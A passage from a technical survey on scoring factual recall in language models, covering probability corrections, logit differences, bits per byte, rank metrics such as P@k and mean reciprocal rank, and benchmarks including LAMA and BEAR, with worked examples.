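It's less certain that the gains came from removing surface-form competition. Holtzman and colleagues checked this with COPA, a test about causes and effects, by reversing the questions. A normal question compares the probabilities of two different reasons after "The bar closed because". They compared the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason, so the scored text was always the same and different wordings couldn't compete. They concluded that competition was the main cause of plain probability's poor results, but their figures give this only mixed support. Reversing the questions raised the accuracy of plain probability for four of the eight models, left one unchanged and lowered it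 for three, including the two largest. The largest GPT-3 scored 85.2% with plain probability, 89.2% with the correction and 83.6% on the reversed questions. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) shows that competing names for the same answer can't change which option is chosen if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", its total would be 0.45, and "whirlpool bath" would still be chosen.

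In tests of six models on three datasets, the correction raised accuracy when the prompt did not list the options. When the prompt did list them and the model benefited from the list, the correction generally lowered accuracy. Listing the options already steers a model toward their exact wording. When the prompt listed the options and included two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of instruction-tuned models.

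An unfinished factual statement doesn't list any options, so it resembles the case where the correction helps. But Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that the correction penalizes answers that are correct for many questions, which are common in factual relations. Suppose a model gives Paris 0.90 and Lyon 0.05 after "The Sorbonne is in the city of", and 0.30 and 0.01 after the same words without the Sorbonne. The corrected scores are 3 for Paris and 5 for Lyon, so the correction would mark the model wrong even though it gives the correct answer a probability of 90%. Corrected scores can also exceed 1, as these do, so they aren't probabilities. For tests of recall, it seems safer to report the corrected score alongside the target probability than in place of it.

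### Renormalized probability

Another way to deal with tokens such as " the" is to ignore them. The researcher picks a candidate set $C$ and divides the target probability by the total probability of the candidates:

$$p_C(t \mid c) = \frac{p(t \mid c)}{\sum_{j \in C} p(j \mid c)}$$

The result is the probability of the target if the model had to choose from $C$. In the four-token example at the start, restricting the candidates to the three cities raises Seattle's probability from 0.839 to 0.844, because "and" had almost no probability. After "The Space Needle is in", where " the" had half the probability, restricting the candidates to Seattle and Portland raises Seattle's probability much more, from 0.06 to 0.98.

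Renormalizing over the candidates removes information about their total probability. If a model gave Seattle 0.0002 and Portland 0.0001, the renormalized probability of Seattle would be 0.67, even though the model would almost never produce either city. The result also depends on which wrong answers the researcher includes. Renormalizing doesn't solve surface-form competition either, because it leaves out any probability the model gave to other names for the target.

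### The logit difference

Studies of a model's internal mechanisms often compare the target with a single foil, which is a chosen wrong object. They subtract the foil's logit from the target's. If $z_t$ and $z_f$ are the two logits, the softmax formula gives

$$\frac{p_t}{p_f} = \frac{e^{z_t} / \sum_j e^{z_j}}{e^{z_f} / \sum_j e^{z_j}} = \frac{e^{z_t}}{e^{z_f}} = e^{z_t - z_f}$$

and taking logarithms of both ends gives

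$$z_t - z_f = \log \frac{p_t}{p_f}$$

Subtracting the foil's log probability from the target's cancels the sum over the vocabulary and leaves the logit difference $\Delta$, which doesn't depend on the logits of other tokens. A difference of 0 means that the two tokens are equally probable. When the candidate set contains only the target and the foil, the target's renormalized probability is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so a difference of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88.

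These measures can disagree about which of two results is better. The first row below is an invented distribution after "in downtown", and the second is the earlier one after "in":

| Prompt ends with | Seattle | Portland | Surprisal of Seattle | Renormalized over the two cities | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in downtown" | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| "in" | 0.06 | 0.001 | 2.81 | 0.98 | 4.09 |

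The first prompt is ten times as likely to produce "Seattle", but the second shows a much stronger preference for Seattle over Portland. The second prompt is therefore better evidence of whether the model can tell the two cities apart.

The weakness of the logit difference is that it depends on the choice of foil. Lu and colleagues give the example of "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with Virginia as the target and Milan as the foil. A model could give Virginia a much higher logit than Milan merely by associating the road's name with the United States, and still rank Maryland first.

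A logit difference can also grow because the foil's logit falls, so Lu and colleagues split their result into two parts. Restoring the expert raised the difference by 0.463 on average, of which 0.394 came from a higher logit for the correct token and 0.069 from a lower logit for the foil. The split alone is not conclusive, because raising all logits by the same amount leaves every probability unchanged. But they also found that the correct token's probability usually rose, which rules out a mere shift of all the logits.

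### Averaging over facts

A test usually covers many facts, and there are two common ways to average them. The arithmetic mean adds up the target probabilities and divides by the number of facts. The mean log-probability does the same with their logarithms. The two can order models differently, as in this invented example with three facts:

| | Fact 1 | Fact 2 | Fact 3 | Mean probability | Mean log-probability |
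|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.60 | −2.37 |
| Model B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |

Model A has the higher mean probability, but Model B has the higher mean log-probability. With three facts, one very low probability can lower the mean probability by at most 1/3, but it can lower the mean log-probability without limit. If Model A's probability for the third fact rose from 0.001 to 0.01, its mean probability would rise by only 0.003, while its mean log-probability would rise from −2.37 to −1.61.

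The arithmetic mean of the target probabilities is the share of facts the model would get right, on average, if the researcher sampled one token for each. The mean log-probability gives more weight to facts that the model has barely begun to learn, which is useful early in training. It is also sensitive to errors in the data, because a wrong recorded answer can have a probability very close to zero. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) adds up the log-probabilities of a benchmark's correct answers instead of generating and grading text, which takes more compute. For a fixed set of questions, this sum orders models the same way as the mean log-probability.

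### Models with different vocabularies

When two models have different vocabularies, their first-token scores may refer to different target tokens, and their per-token averages depend on how finely each tokenizer splits the text. According to *Parameter Golf* (2026), a token averages about 2.4 bytes of text with a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens and about 3.7 bytes with one of 8,192 (an unaccented Latin letter takes one byte). If two models with these vocabularies gave a text the same total probability, the one with the larger vocabulary would have about 54% higher average surprisal per token because it used fewer tokens.

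The usual solution is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which is the same for every model:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\sum_i \log_2 p_i}{B}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of each token in the answer, given everything before it, and $B$ is the number of bytes in the answer. In the earlier example, two models both gave "New Zealand" a probability of 0.12, but one split it into two tokens and the other into three. Both get 0.25 bits per byte, counting the leading space. *TokEval* (2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, adds that $B$ must be counted from the original text, because some tokenizers alter characters and the length of the decoded text can therefore differ between models.

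For a single answer, dividing by bytes doesn't affect which model scores better. It matters when a researcher averages answers of different lengths, and it can mislead across languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) notes that Khmer characters typically take three bytes each, so an answer with the same surprisal and the same number of characters gets a third as many bits per byte in Khmer as in English. Even within one language, *Multiscale Byte Language Models* (2025) cautions that normalizing by length reduces but doesn't eliminate the bias from different tokenizers.

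### Following learning and predicting accuracy

Because probability changes gradually, it could make progress easier to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues examined this in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), using five model families and twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute at each step in converting log-probability to accuracy.

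On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. Converting the log-probability to a probability did not change the rank correlations, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Renormalizing over the answer options cut the share of questions above 0.75 to about 40%, and converting the result to right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

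Accuracy on multiple-choice questions also depends on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. Suppose the correct answer to a question with four options has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the other 0.6 is spread evenly over the three wrong options, but wrong if it is all on one of them. Predicting accuracy therefore requires forecasting the probability of each wrong option too. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this need, because shifts between wrong options don't cancel out.

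This doesn't make renormalized probability or accuracy worse measures of knowledge. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as models grow. A model that learns only that a city should follow "in downtown" might raise the probabilities of both Seattle and Portland from 0.001 to 0.01. Seattle's surprisal would fall by 2.3, but the logit difference would stay at 0, correctly indicating that the model hasn't learned which city has the Space Needle. A smooth rise in target probability is therefore evidence of factual learning only if the probabilities of the wrong answers don't rise with it.

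In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether smoother scores help developers make decisions. They compared the usual scores on 30 benchmarks with the bits per byte of the correct answers. For each measure, they divided the spread of scores across models by the fluctuation late in a single training run. For models with a billion parameters, switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 10.0 to 31.5 on the average of all the benchmarks, and from 27.9 to 61.8 on TriviaQA.

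They also checked how often small models predicted which of two training datasets would produce the better large model. On TriviaQA, the predictions were right 68.3% of the time with the usual score and 85.3% with bits per byte. However, they used the same score to rank the small and large models, so this shows that bits per byte is consistent across sizes, but not that it predicts how many questions a large model will answer correctly. There were also exceptions, such as questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, where the error in forecasting a 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 3.5% to 18.6%.

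The advantage of probability over accuracy seems to shrink as models improve. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared ways of scoring 26 models with 2 billion parameters each, trained on Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish text. They looked for scores that rose during training, were clearly above chance and kept the models in a stable order. The probability of the correct answer worked best for these small models, but accuracy became increasingly competitive for three larger ones with at least 7 billion parameters. That makes sense, because a model that already gets many questions right has many correct answers whose probabilities are close to those of the competing answers, so accuracy changes more often.

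Accuracy can still miss learning late in training. Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, measured how much the likelihood of a question and its answer varied among eight models trained on web text from different years. They then followed six other models through training and measured how much more likely the correct answer was than the most likely wrong one. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, this margin grew faster late in training when the correct answer's likelihood varied more between years than the wrong answers' did. This difference in variation had no detectable effect on whether the models answered the question correctly at the end of training.

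## What the rank of the target token shows

The rank of the target token is one plus the number of candidates that the model scores above it. If $z_j$ is the logit of token $j$, $t$ is the target token and $C$ is the candidate set, then

$$r = 1 + \left|\{\, j \in C : z_j > z_t \,\}\right|$$

where the vertical bars mean the number of tokens in the set. Rank ignores how far apart the scores are, so a narrow first place counts the same as a clear one.

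A token's probability limits how low it can rank. If the target token has rank $r$, then $r-1$ other tokens are more probable. These $r$ probabilities can't sum to more than 1, so the target's is at most $1/r$. A token with a probability of 0.05 must therefore be in the top 20, and one above 0.5 must be first. But a token can rank first with a tiny probability if the model spreads the rest over thousands of others.

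### Eight facts worked through

The table below uses eight of the prompts for which Petroni and colleagues printed BERT-large's top five tokens. The rows are only examples, and their averages don't estimate how well BERT-large did overall. The calculations treat the printed log-probabilities as natural logarithms.

| Prompt | Target token | Top token | Log-probability of target | Probability of target | Rank of target |
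|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in ___ | Florence | Rome | −1.8 | 0.165 | 2 |
| Adolphe Adam died in ___ | Paris | Paris | −0.5 | 0.607 | 1 |
| English bulldog is a subclass of ___ | dog | dogs | −2.4 | 0.091 | 3 |
| The official language of Mauritius is ___ | English | English | −0.6 | 0.549 | 1 |
| Hamburg Airport is named after ___ | Hamburg | Hess | −7.5 | 0.0006 | 4 |
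| iPod Touch is produced by ___ | Apple | Apple | −1.6 | 0.202 | 1 |
| Kenya maintains diplomatic relations with ___ | Uganda | India | −3.2 | 0.041 | 2 |
| The native language of Mammootty is ___ | Malayalam | Malayalam | −0.2 | 0.819 | 1 |

Precision at k (P@k) is the share of facts whose target token is among the k highest-ranked candidates. The mean reciprocal rank averages $1/r$ over the facts, where $r$ is the rank of the target token, so a target ranked first counts 1, one ranked second counts 1/2 and one ranked tenth counts 1/10. The median rank is the middle value when the ranks are sorted.

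| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P@1 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
| P@3 | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| P@5 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | (1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 8 | 0.70 |
| Median rank | halfway between 1 and 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean rank | 15 / 8 | 1.9 |
| Mean probability | 2.47 / 8 | 0.31 |
| Geometric mean probability | $e^{-17.8/8}$ | 0.11 |

For the Hamburg Airport prompt, "Hamburg" ranks fourth out of about 21,000 tokens, but its probability is only about 0.0006. The negative log-probabilities of the eight targets add up to 17.8, and "Hamburg" accounts for 7.5 of that. Without this prompt, the geometric mean of the target probabilities would double to 0.23, while the mean reciprocal rank would only rise from 0.70 to 0.76.

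"Hamburg" ranks so high because the other candidates also had low probabilities. The top token, "Hess", had a probability of about 0.0009, and the top five shared less than 0.4%. BERT must have spread the rest of the probability over more than 1,700 less probable tokens, given it to tokens outside the vocabulary that Petroni and colleagues ranked, or both. Fourth place out of 21,000 is far better than chance, but BERT would almost never produce the answer, even though the word is in the prompt.

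Probability and rank can also differ on which fact the model recalls better. "Dog" has more than twice the probability of "Uganda" but a worse rank, because two candidates are more probable than "dog" for its prompt and only one is more probable than "Uganda" for its prompt.

P@k measures how often the correct token is among the model's top k tokens, although its name suggests the share of those k tokens that are correct. If each fact has one correct object, four of the top five tokens are wrong even when P@5 is 1.00. Researchers who work on filling gaps in databases usually call the same measure "hits at k", which describes it better.

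### Averaging the ranks

One bad result can dominate the mean rank, the most obvious average. If "Hamburg" had ranked 4,000th instead of fourth, the mean rank would have risen from 1.9 to 501, while the median would have stayed at 1.5 and the mean reciprocal rank would have fallen only from 0.70 to 0.67. *Knowledge Graph Embedding for Link Prediction* (2020), a comparison of methods for predicting missing database facts, notes that researchers had begun to replace the mean rank with the mean reciprocal rank for this reason.

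The mean reciprocal rank has the opposite weakness, since it depends almost entirely on the best ranks. Moving an answer from second place to first adds 0.5 to its reciprocal rank. Moving it from 4,000th to 400th adds only about 0.002, although a model that improves this much early in training has probably learned something about the fact. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* (2022) recommends the geometric mean of the ranks as a compromise. In the example, the geometric mean would rise from 1.6 to 3.8.

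### Ties

The definition at the start of this section gives tied tokens the best rank available, so two tokens that share the highest score both rank first. Other rules give them the worst rank, the average rank, a random rank, or ranks in the order the program processed them.

*On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction* (2020) argues for the average rule because the best-rank rule rewards models that give many candidates the same score. Under the best-rank rule, a model that gave all 21,000 tokens the same logit would get a perfect score on every fact. Under the average rule, each target would rank about 10,500th, the same as its expected rank if the tokens were ordered at random.

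In the Conti example, the log-probabilities of "Rome" and "Florence" both round to −1.8. Petroni and colleagues list Rome first, so its unrounded score was presumably higher, and the table above ranks Florence second. If the two had tied exactly, the best-rank rule would have raised P@1 from 0.50 to 0.63.

Exact ties are a practical problem with current models because many run in bfloat16, a low-precision number format. Between 16 and 32, bfloat16 can only represent multiples of 0.125, so two logits that differ by less than that can round to the same value. Converting them to a more precise format afterwards doesn't restore the difference.

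### Filtered ranking

The filtered rank leaves out a fact's other true objects, as Petroni and colleagues did when they tested one object at a time. They took the rule from Bordes, Usunier and colleagues (2013), in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*, which introduced a way of representing the entries in a database as points in space and the relations as shifts between them. If $O$ is the set of other true objects, the filtered rank is

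$$r_{\text{filtered}} = 1 + \left|\{\, j \in C \setminus O : z_j > z_t \,\}\right|$$

The raw rank leaves the other correct objects in the ranking. Suppose that a model ranks the five languages that KAMEL lists for Natalie Portman in the top five places. If a researcher tests each language as a separate fact, the raw ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so the model gets a P@1 of 20% and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.46 even though it has made no mistakes. The filtered rank, which leaves out the other correct languages, is 1 for all five.

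In the eight-fact example, filtering out "India" for the Kenya prompt would raise P@1 to 0.63 and the mean reciprocal rank to 0.76. But a true object that is missing from the data still counts as a mistake.

### The LAMA probe

Petroni and colleagues called their 2019 test LAMA, for "LAnguage Model Analysis", and many later tests reuse its facts or templates. It has four sources:

| Source | Content | Relations | Facts | P@1 of BERT-large |
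|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google-RE | Places and dates of birth and places of death, which people extracted from Wikipedia | 3 | 5,527 | 10.5% |
| T-REx | Wikidata triples, matched automatically to Wikipedia text | 41 | 34,039 | 32.3% |
| ConceptNet | Common sense, such as "Ravens can fly" | 16 | 11,458 | 19.2% |
| SQuAD | Questions from a reading test, reworded as statements | – | 305 | 17.4% |

"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" uses one handwritten template for each relation in Google-RE and T-REx, and at most 1,000 facts per relation from T-REx. For each ConceptNet fact, it uses an existing sentence that contains both the subject and the object, and hides the object. The SQuAD questions are rewritten by hand as statements with a blank, so "Who developed the theory of relativity?" becomes "The theory of relativity was developed by ___".

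They tested six models with 94 million to 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Two process text from left to right (fairseq-fconv and Transformer-XL), two were versions of ELMo, which combines a left-to-right network with a right-to-left one, and two were versions of BERT. Every model ranked only the shared vocabulary of about 21,000 tokens. They left out GPT-2 because OpenAI had not yet released the large version.

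On T-REx, BERT-large had a P@1 of 32.3%, BERT-base 31.1%, and Transformer-XL 18.3%. The other three models were below 9%. BERT was trained on 3.3 billion words and Transformer-XL on 103 million, so the gap between them doesn't show that BERT's design is better at storing facts. Petroni and colleagues point out that they compared trained models, not designs.

BERT-large's P@1 was much higher for one-to-one relations, such as a country and its capital (74.5%), than for relations where many subjects share an object (34.2%) or many-to-many relations (24.3%). The one-to-one category contains only two relations, with 937 facts in total, so it had little effect on the overall P@1.

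The total of 32.3% is an average over relations and not over facts. Adolphs, Dhuliawala and Hofmann (2021), in *How to Query Language Models?*, write out the calculation. For $n$ relations, where $R_i$ is the set of facts for relation $i$,

$$\text{P@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\text{number of facts in } R_i \text{ with rank} \le k}{|R_i|}$$

Each relation therefore counts equally in the average, however many facts it has. On Google-RE, BERT-large scored 16.1% on places of birth, 1.4% on dates of birth and 14.0% on places of death, which average 10.5%. Pooling all the facts would raise this to 11.0%, because places of birth make up more than half of them.

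BERT-large ranked the correct object first for about 32% of the T-REx facts, in the top 10 for about 60%, and in the top 100 for about 80%. Petroni and colleagues suggest that another system could use a correct answer that ranks high but not first. Adolphs and colleagues include a cutoff k in their definition of knowledge, so that a model knows a fact "@3" if the correct object is in the top three. By that definition, the share of facts that BERT-large knew depends on k.

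The choice of k can also change how systems compare. On the SQuAD statements, Petroni and colleagues compared BERT-large with DrQA, a system that searches Wikipedia for the answer. DrQA's P@1 was more than twice BERT-large's (37.5% against 17.4%), but its P@10 was only slightly higher (63.5% against 57.1%).

Petroni and colleagues found a strong positive correlation between P@1 and the log-probability of BERT-large's top token, so the model's first choice was more often correct when it had a high probability. P@1 also rose with the number of times the object appeared in the training text, but not with the number of times the subject did.

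Petroni and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on what the models know, because another template sometimes worked better than the one they had chosen. Adolphs and colleagues gave some support to this view by putting ten completed examples of the same relation before each prompt, which raised BERT-large's P@1 on T-REx from 32.3% to 44.8%. But the lower score doesn't show that the model knows at least 32.3% of the facts, because it also counts correct guesses, such as when the model favors an object that is common for the relation.

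### How the candidate set changes the result

Removing wrong candidates can improve the target's rank but never worsen it, so a rank is hard to interpret without knowing which candidates were included. Researchers commonly rank the target against the model's whole vocabulary, the vocabulary shared by the models being compared, or a typed list containing only answers of the right kind.

Ranking the target token against the whole vocabulary is closest to how the model generates text, but it makes the result depend also on whether the model predicts the right kind of word. BERT-large's top five tokens for "The Sharon Cuneta Show was created in ___" were Manila, Philippines, February, December and Argentina. The recorded answer, "Philippines", ranks second. It would rank first on a list of countries, because "Manila" would not be a candidate.

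A shared vocabulary is fairer when models have vocabularies of very different sizes, because a larger vocabulary gives the target more competitors. However, the shared vocabulary shrinks with each model added to the comparison, and so does the number of facts with a one-token answer. Wiland, Ploner and Akbik (2024), in *BEAR*, calculated that testing RoBERTa-base, a model similar to BERT, would mean dropping an average of 63% of the T-REx facts per relation, and all of those about musical instruments.

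Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, recommend typed lists. They translated LAMA into 53 languages and took every object recorded for a relation as the candidate set for that relation. For objects of several tokens, the average P@1 of a multilingual BERT was 17% with typed lists and 3% without them. They give three reasons for the gap:

- The model doesn't always recognize what kind of answer the template requires. After "[X] was born in", the multilingual BERT predicted years, while the English one predicted cities.
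- Some correct answers don't fit the grammar of the template. French uses "à Chypre", "au Mexique" and "en Inde" for "in Cyprus", "in Mexico" and "in India", so no single template suits all three.
- Without a list, the model has to find the right combination of tokens among all possible combinations.

Kassner and colleagues conclude that a typed list comes closer to measuring knowledge alone. That seems right, but a shorter list also makes it easier to guess correctly. If a model ranks $N$ candidates at random, P@k is $k/N$ on average and the mean rank is $(N+1)/2$:

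| Candidate set | P@1 by chance | P@5 by chance | P@10 by chance | Mean reciprocal rank by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 continents | 14% | 71% | 100% | 0.37 |
| 25 answers | 4% | 20% | 40% | 0.15 |
| 21,000 tokens | 0.005% | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.0005 |

For the relation between a place and its continent, P@10 is useless with a typed list, because all seven continents fit in the top ten. Even with the whole vocabulary, a model that has learned only that a continent comes next could put every one-token continent in its top ten for every place. P@1 still separates good models from bad ones. On a list of continents, Ploner, Wiland and colleagues (2024), in *LM-Pub-Quiz*, measured accuracies of 98% for Mistral-7B, 62% for GPT-2 and 45% for RoBERTa-base.

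A simple way to adjust for guessing is to subtract the chance score and rescale the result, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}$$

For P@10 on seven continents this gives 0/0, since the test provides no information. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction* adjusts scores by assuming that a guesser is equally likely to place the correct answer at any rank. That assumption fails if some answers are much more common than others. Wiland and colleagues found that the correct answer was "Antarctica" for 72% of LAMA's continent facts, many of which concern small islands, so a model could score 72% by always answering "Antarctica".

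### Ranking a closed list: BEAR

Wiland and colleagues designed BEAR to avoid these problems. It has 60 relations and 7,731 facts from Wikidata. Each relation has its own closed list of answers, about 23 on average, and every answer on a list is correct equally often. The researchers left out relations that change quickly, such as where a person lives, and those for which Wikidata's lists of objects are often incomplete. When they checked 100 random facts from the larger edition of BEAR, about 11% had more than one correct answer on the list. Of LAMA's T-REx facts, with BERT's vocabulary as the candidates, 35% did.

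The test puts each answer into the sentence and adds up the log-probabilities of all the sentence's tokens. For "The capital of Uganda is ...", Wiland and colleagues illustrate the ranking with log-probabilities of −6.2 for Kampala, −7.1 for Bandar Seri Begawan, −8.4 for Thimphu and −9.8 for Buenos Aires. Kampala ranks first, and a softmax over the four scores gives it a renormalized probability of 0.65. Because the method scores whole sentences, it works for answers of any length and for both left-to-right and masked models. For a masked model, the program has to hide each token in turn and rerun the model, which gives only an approximate score for the sentence.

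BEAR counts only how often the correct answer ranks first. Wiland and colleagues consider this sufficient because the list of candidate answers is already short. Chance performance supports their view, since ranking 25 candidates at random would give a P@10 of 40%.

They tested 22 models, the newest from early 2024. Random guessing scores 4.7%. GPT-2 scored 13.5%, BERT-large 19.9%, GPT-2 XL 26.2%, OPT-30B 47.9% and Llama-2-13B 66.9%. In the larger edition, which has longer lists and less well-known subjects, Llama-2-13B scored 42.0%. BioGPT, which was trained only on the titles and abstracts of biomedical papers, scored 10.8% on the standard edition. As expected, that is well below GPT-2 models of similar design, but it is more than twice the chance score, so even a balanced list doesn't eliminate good guesses.

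A correct answer can rank second because the model narrowly missed it or because the prompt was ambiguous. The errors that Wiland and colleagues list for Llama-2-13B include both cases. For the developer of iOS, the model gave Google a renormalized probability of 0.42 and Apple, the correct answer, 0.34. For the country that "Ronaldo" represents, it gave Portugal 0.95 and Brazil 0.03. Brazil is counted as correct because the Wikidata entry is about the Brazilian player, but the model's answer evidently refers to Cristiano Ronaldo.

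*LM-Pub-Quiz*, the software that followed BEAR, directly compares candidate sets. BERT-base scored 31.3% on T-REx when the candidates were its whole vocabulary and 40.5% when they were a list of answers. On BEAR, which has harder facts as well as balanced lists, it scored 18.4%.

The candidate set can also change how much a model appears to forget. Ploner and colleagues trained BERT-base further on scientific abstracts, mostly from physics, and tested it on T-REx after each stage. The table shows its scores as a share of what it scored before this training:

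| Stage of further training | Whole vocabulary | List of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 72% |
| 2 | 10% | 50% |
| 3 | 4% | 39% |
| 4 | 4% | 39% |

After BERT was trained on abstracts, its top three tokens for "The native language of Marie Curie is ___" were "considered", "discussed" and "presented". The training had shifted its predictions towards the wording of abstracts. BERT therefore seems to have lost nearly all its factual recall when the candidate set is the whole vocabulary, but this result doesn't show whether it could still tell Polish from French.

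The list of answers gives a more plausible result, though it somewhat overstates the model's performance. Ploner and colleagues estimate that random guessing would score about 10% of the original result on the list. After adjusting for guessing, the model kept about 32% of its lead over chance, compared with 39% of its raw score. They also report that the score on BEAR fell the least. Some of that difference also comes from guessing, because BEAR's chance score of 4.7% is about a quarter of BERT-base's original 18.4%.

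### When the answers have to be reliable

P@k measures how often the right answer appears near the top, but it doesn't show which answers to trust. Veseli, Singhania and colleagues (2023) argue in *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* that it is therefore unsuitable for deciding whether a model can add facts to a database such as Wikidata. Yago, another large database, has a validated accuracy above 95%, and Google kept its Knowledge Vault out of use partly because its accuracy did not reach 99%. A list of ten candidates with one right answer can't be used to add facts to such a database unless someone checks it.

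Veseli and colleagues instead measure recall at 90% precision. They sort a model's predictions by probability, accept them from the top down for as long as at least 90% of the accepted ones are correct, and report the share of facts this covers. In the eight-fact example, BERT-large's top tokens in order of probability are Malayalam (0.82), dogs (0.74), Paris (0.61), English (0.55), Apple (0.20), Rome (0.17), India (0.05) and Hess (0.0009). The second prediction, "dogs", doesn't match the recorded answer "dog", so accepting it would lower precision to 50%. Only the first prediction is accepted, and recall is 1/8, although P@1 is 1/2.

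If "dogs" counts as correct, the first five predictions are all right, precision stays above 90% until "Rome", and recall rises to 5/8. This one marking decision multiplies the score by five but raises P@1 only from 0.50 to 0.63. The measure is therefore very sensitive to confident answers that the researcher marks as wrong, and good alias lists matter even more for it than for P@1.

Veseli and colleagues tested BERT on LAMA's T-REx facts and on WD-Known, their own random sample of nearly 4 million Wikidata facts for the same 41 relations. The recall at 90% precision varied enormously:

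| Relation | LAMA | WD-Known |
|---|---|---|
| Native language | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Manufacturer of a product | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Capital of a place | 0.60 | 0.01 |
| Place of birth | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Continent | 0.004 | 0 |

The continent relation, where a high P@10 takes almost no knowledge, gave almost no answers at this level of reliability. Results for the manufacturer relation were good on LAMA but poor on the random sample. Veseli and colleagues attribute such differences to LAMA's restriction to subjects with a Wikipedia page, and they conclude that LAMA overestimates how useful a model would be. That is probably true, but WD-Known is also harder because nearly half of its objects have several tokens, which BERT can't produce in a single gap even when it knows the fact.

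They then tested whether a probability threshold that gave 90% precision on facts recorded in Wikidata would do the same for facts it lacked. For seven relations, they took the best version of BERT they had, in most cases after further training, and kept only predictions above the threshold. People checked 50 predictions for each relation and rated 90% of those about citizenship as true or plausible, 82% of those about native language, and only 22% of those about manufacturers. Citizenship was the only relation that reached 90%. A high probability was still a useful guide for some relations, but the precision measured on recorded facts was not a reliable estimate of precision on missing ones.

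## Whether a correct completion shows that the model has learned the fact

If a model ranks " Seattle" first after "The Space Needle is in downtown", the obvious conclusion is that it has learned where the Space Needle is. That conclusion needs two premises:

1. The model ranks the right object first.
2. It would not do so unless it had learned this fact about this subject.

The probability and rank of "Seattle" after "The Space Needle is in downtown" can be measured, but taking a high score to show that the model has learned the fact is an assumption, and it can fail in several ways. The model might favor "Seattle" after "is in downtown" whatever the subject is. The subject's name might suggest the answer. Or the model might associate "Space Needle" with "Seattle" without having learned how the two are related.

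BERT's training text probably included the Wikipedia sentences behind the Google-RE facts, but Petroni and colleagues cautioned that the model might have learned only which subjects and objects tend to occur together.

### Common answers

The cheapest way to get facts right is to ignore the subject. A frequency baseline ranks the objects by how common they are for the relation, so it gives every subject the same answer. Petroni and colleagues counted the objects in the test data itself, which makes their baseline the best possible score for a model that never changes its answer within a relation. On the T-REx part of LAMA, the P@1 scores (in %) were:

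| Type of relation | Frequency baseline | BERT-large | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1.78 | 74.5 | 72.7 |
| Many-to-one | 23.85 | 34.2 | 10.4 |
| Many-to-many | 21.95 | 24.3 | 2.4 |
| All | 22.03 | 32.3 | 10.3 |

A baseline that always gives the same answer for a relation could therefore reach about two thirds of BERT-large's overall score. BERT-large's lead almost disappears on many-to-many relations, and on Google-RE's dates of birth it did worse than the baseline (1.4% against 1.9%).

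BERT-large's margin of 10.3 points over the baseline shows only that at least 10.3 of its 32.3 points come from facts that the baseline gets wrong. The true figure could be anywhere up to 32.3, because BERT had no access to the answer counts and could easily miss facts that the baseline gets right. The margin therefore does not estimate how much BERT-large has learned. Transformer-XL, for example, scored below the baseline overall but got 36.5% of the one-to-one facts right, which no constant answer could do.

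### Prompt bias

The template alone can make a model favor certain objects, even without information about how often each object is the answer. This preference is called prompt bias, and it persists when a researcher removes or changes the subject. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, measured it in BERT-large with two experiments.

In the first, they built a new dataset, WIKI-UNI, with the same 41 relations as T-REx but with every object of a relation equally common. The five most common objects of a relation cover 48% of the facts in LAMA on average, but only 8% in WIKI-UNI. The distribution of BERT-large's predictions barely changed, with its five most frequent predictions covering 58% of the facts in LAMA and 52% in WIKI-UNI. Its P@1 fell from 30.4% on LAMA to 16.5% on WIKI-UNI.

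In the second experiment, they hid both the subject and the object, so BERT had to fill the second gap in "___ was born in ___". For more than half of the relations, the resulting distribution had a correlation above 0.6 with the predictions BERT made on WIKI-UNI when it could see the subjects.

Cao and colleagues conclude that the earlier scores mainly measured how well the templates happened to fit the answers in LAMA. Their numbers are also compatible with a milder conclusion. The best constant answer would score 22.0% on LAMA but only 1.7% on WIKI-UNI, so BERT-large's margin over it was actually larger on the balanced set (14.8 points against 8.3). The bias was real and inflated the score, but the subject still made a large difference. (The two sets have different subjects, and WIKI-UNI doesn't exclude names that give away the answer, so the margins aren't strictly comparable.)

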